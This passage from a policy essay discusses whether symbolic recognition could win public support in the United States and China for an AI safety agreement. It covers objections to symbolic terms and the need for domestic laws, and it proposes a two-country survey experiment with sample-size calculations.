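No published study appears to have tested whether sacred values or recognition affect support for an AI agreement. Much of the strategic literature assumes that states want security. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), for example, models them as rational actors that put their survival first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) attributes competition to the need to protect national interests, not to "a desire for dominance".

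CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) argues that experts on military and economic competition often miss the moral stakes. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes a contest over privacy, human agency and the relationship between the individual and the state. Both works suggest why some Americans might see a compromise with China as a betrayal, though neither is an experiment.

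The closest evidence comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents also showed signs of a sacred value, such as insensitivity to consequences and quantity. The researchers later gave some participants a task in which using AI would help them. People whose moral opposition had been one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less.

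This is evidence that such answers can predict behaviour, though declining to use a program is much easier than fighting a treaty. But people who object to AI on principle might welcome limits on it. The people likely to resist an agreement are those who think their country must never accept a limit, and nobody seems to have measured how many of them there are.

### Objections to symbolic terms

Critics can reasonably argue that symbolic terms are irrelevant because the stakes are mainly military and economic. They are probably right about strict limits on training, since no preamble would reassure a government that expected its rival to cheat and gain a decisive weapon.

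The objection is weaker for reporting and testing, which require each side to give up much less. Security concerns can also favour a deal. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that states care most about survival, yet it argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. If both governments would be safer with an agreement, the remaining obstacles could include how they present it at home, which was also an obstacle in 1974, when Ford insisted on equal missile numbers.

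A government could also accept the recognition and then do nothing. American diplomats complain that China uses dialogue as political leverage, and cite its decision to end climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. One precaution is to make the recognition conditional, as Ireland did in 1998 when it agreed to give up its territorial claim. The AI preamble could be written to take effect only after both countries had exchanged their first test results. Either side could still break the agreement later. But if China did so, the United States would have lost little by giving the recognition, since China is already its legal equal. If it had offered chips instead, it could not recall those it had already delivered.

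The worry that fine words will replace safeguards is harder to answer. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). A government that promised to keep humans in control might therefore reassure voters with a promise that nobody knows how to keep. The agreement should require actions that developers can take, such as running a test, reporting a failure or shutting down a model. Negotiators could also settle these duties before they write the preamble, so that there is nothing to celebrate until the practical terms exist.

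Recognition between presidents does not bind the companies that build most of the models. Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a few companies and the other between two superpowers. Companies and their governments also do not always make the same commitments. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) points out that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the corporate safety pledges at Seoul in 2024, although China did not join the governments' statement there.

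Each country would therefore need a domestic law requiring developers to run the tests and report incidents. Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In the meantime, Burnham can ask companies to be transparent, but he has no dedicated AI law to make them comply. The US federal government has resisted state regulation and left the matter to Congress. The draft agreement should not take effect until both countries have passed the necessary laws, even if this delays it by years.

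### A survey experiment in both countries

Researchers could adapt the 2007 experiments with Israelis and Palestinians to the draft agreement. They would first identify absolutists by asking people in the United States and China whether any benefit would be great enough for their country to accept an international limit on AI. They would then randomly show each person one of three deals:

| Deal | In China | In the United States |
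|---|---|---|
| Basic | Both countries accept the duties on reporting and testing | The same |
| With a material incentive | The United States also licenses more advanced chips | China also guarantees supplies of critical minerals |
| With a symbolic concession | The United States also recognises China as an equal author of the rules | China also acknowledges American scientists' leading part in creating modern AI |

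Participants would rate their approval and anger. They could also choose whether to sign a petition, as a small test of whether they would act on their answers. The researchers may have guessed wrongly about what each public wants to hear, so they should test the symbolic concessions on a small group first.

The main question is whether an added term affects absolutists differently from everyone else. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is 0.3 points. Each effect compares two groups, so the calculation involves four group averages. For the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of people in each group is

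n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 785

Splitting absolutists and non-absolutists among three deals makes six groups, which would require about 4,700 people per country. If the researchers corrected for testing the material incentive and the symbolic concession separately, they would need about 950 people per group. They could also add a fourth deal with both additions, which the 2007 experiments did not test. This would require another 1,570 people per country at the original group size.

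Finding enough absolutists could be the most expensive part. If they made up 14% of the public, as in the Iranian survey on nuclear energy, the researchers would have to screen about 16,800 people to fill three groups of 785. They could get the same statistical power from about 9,800 people by keeping everyone they surveyed, because the larger number of non-absolutists would partly make up for having fewer absolutists. The share of absolutists could easily be lower than 14%. In a 2025 poll of 1,000 Americans, only 8% called AI extremely immoral, though that question measures a different attitude (Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* (2025)).

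Running the survey in China would be difficult, because the authorities restrict political polling and respondents may give the answer they think is safe. But Quek and Johnston have tested Chinese reactions to a retreat in a territorial dispute, which is at least as sensitive. An independent team should preregister the experiment and use the same questions in both countries.

If the chips or minerals angered absolutists and the symbolic concession calmed them, negotiators would have good reason to begin with recognition. If there were hardly any absolutists in either country, negotiators could bargain over material terms with less fear of public backlash.
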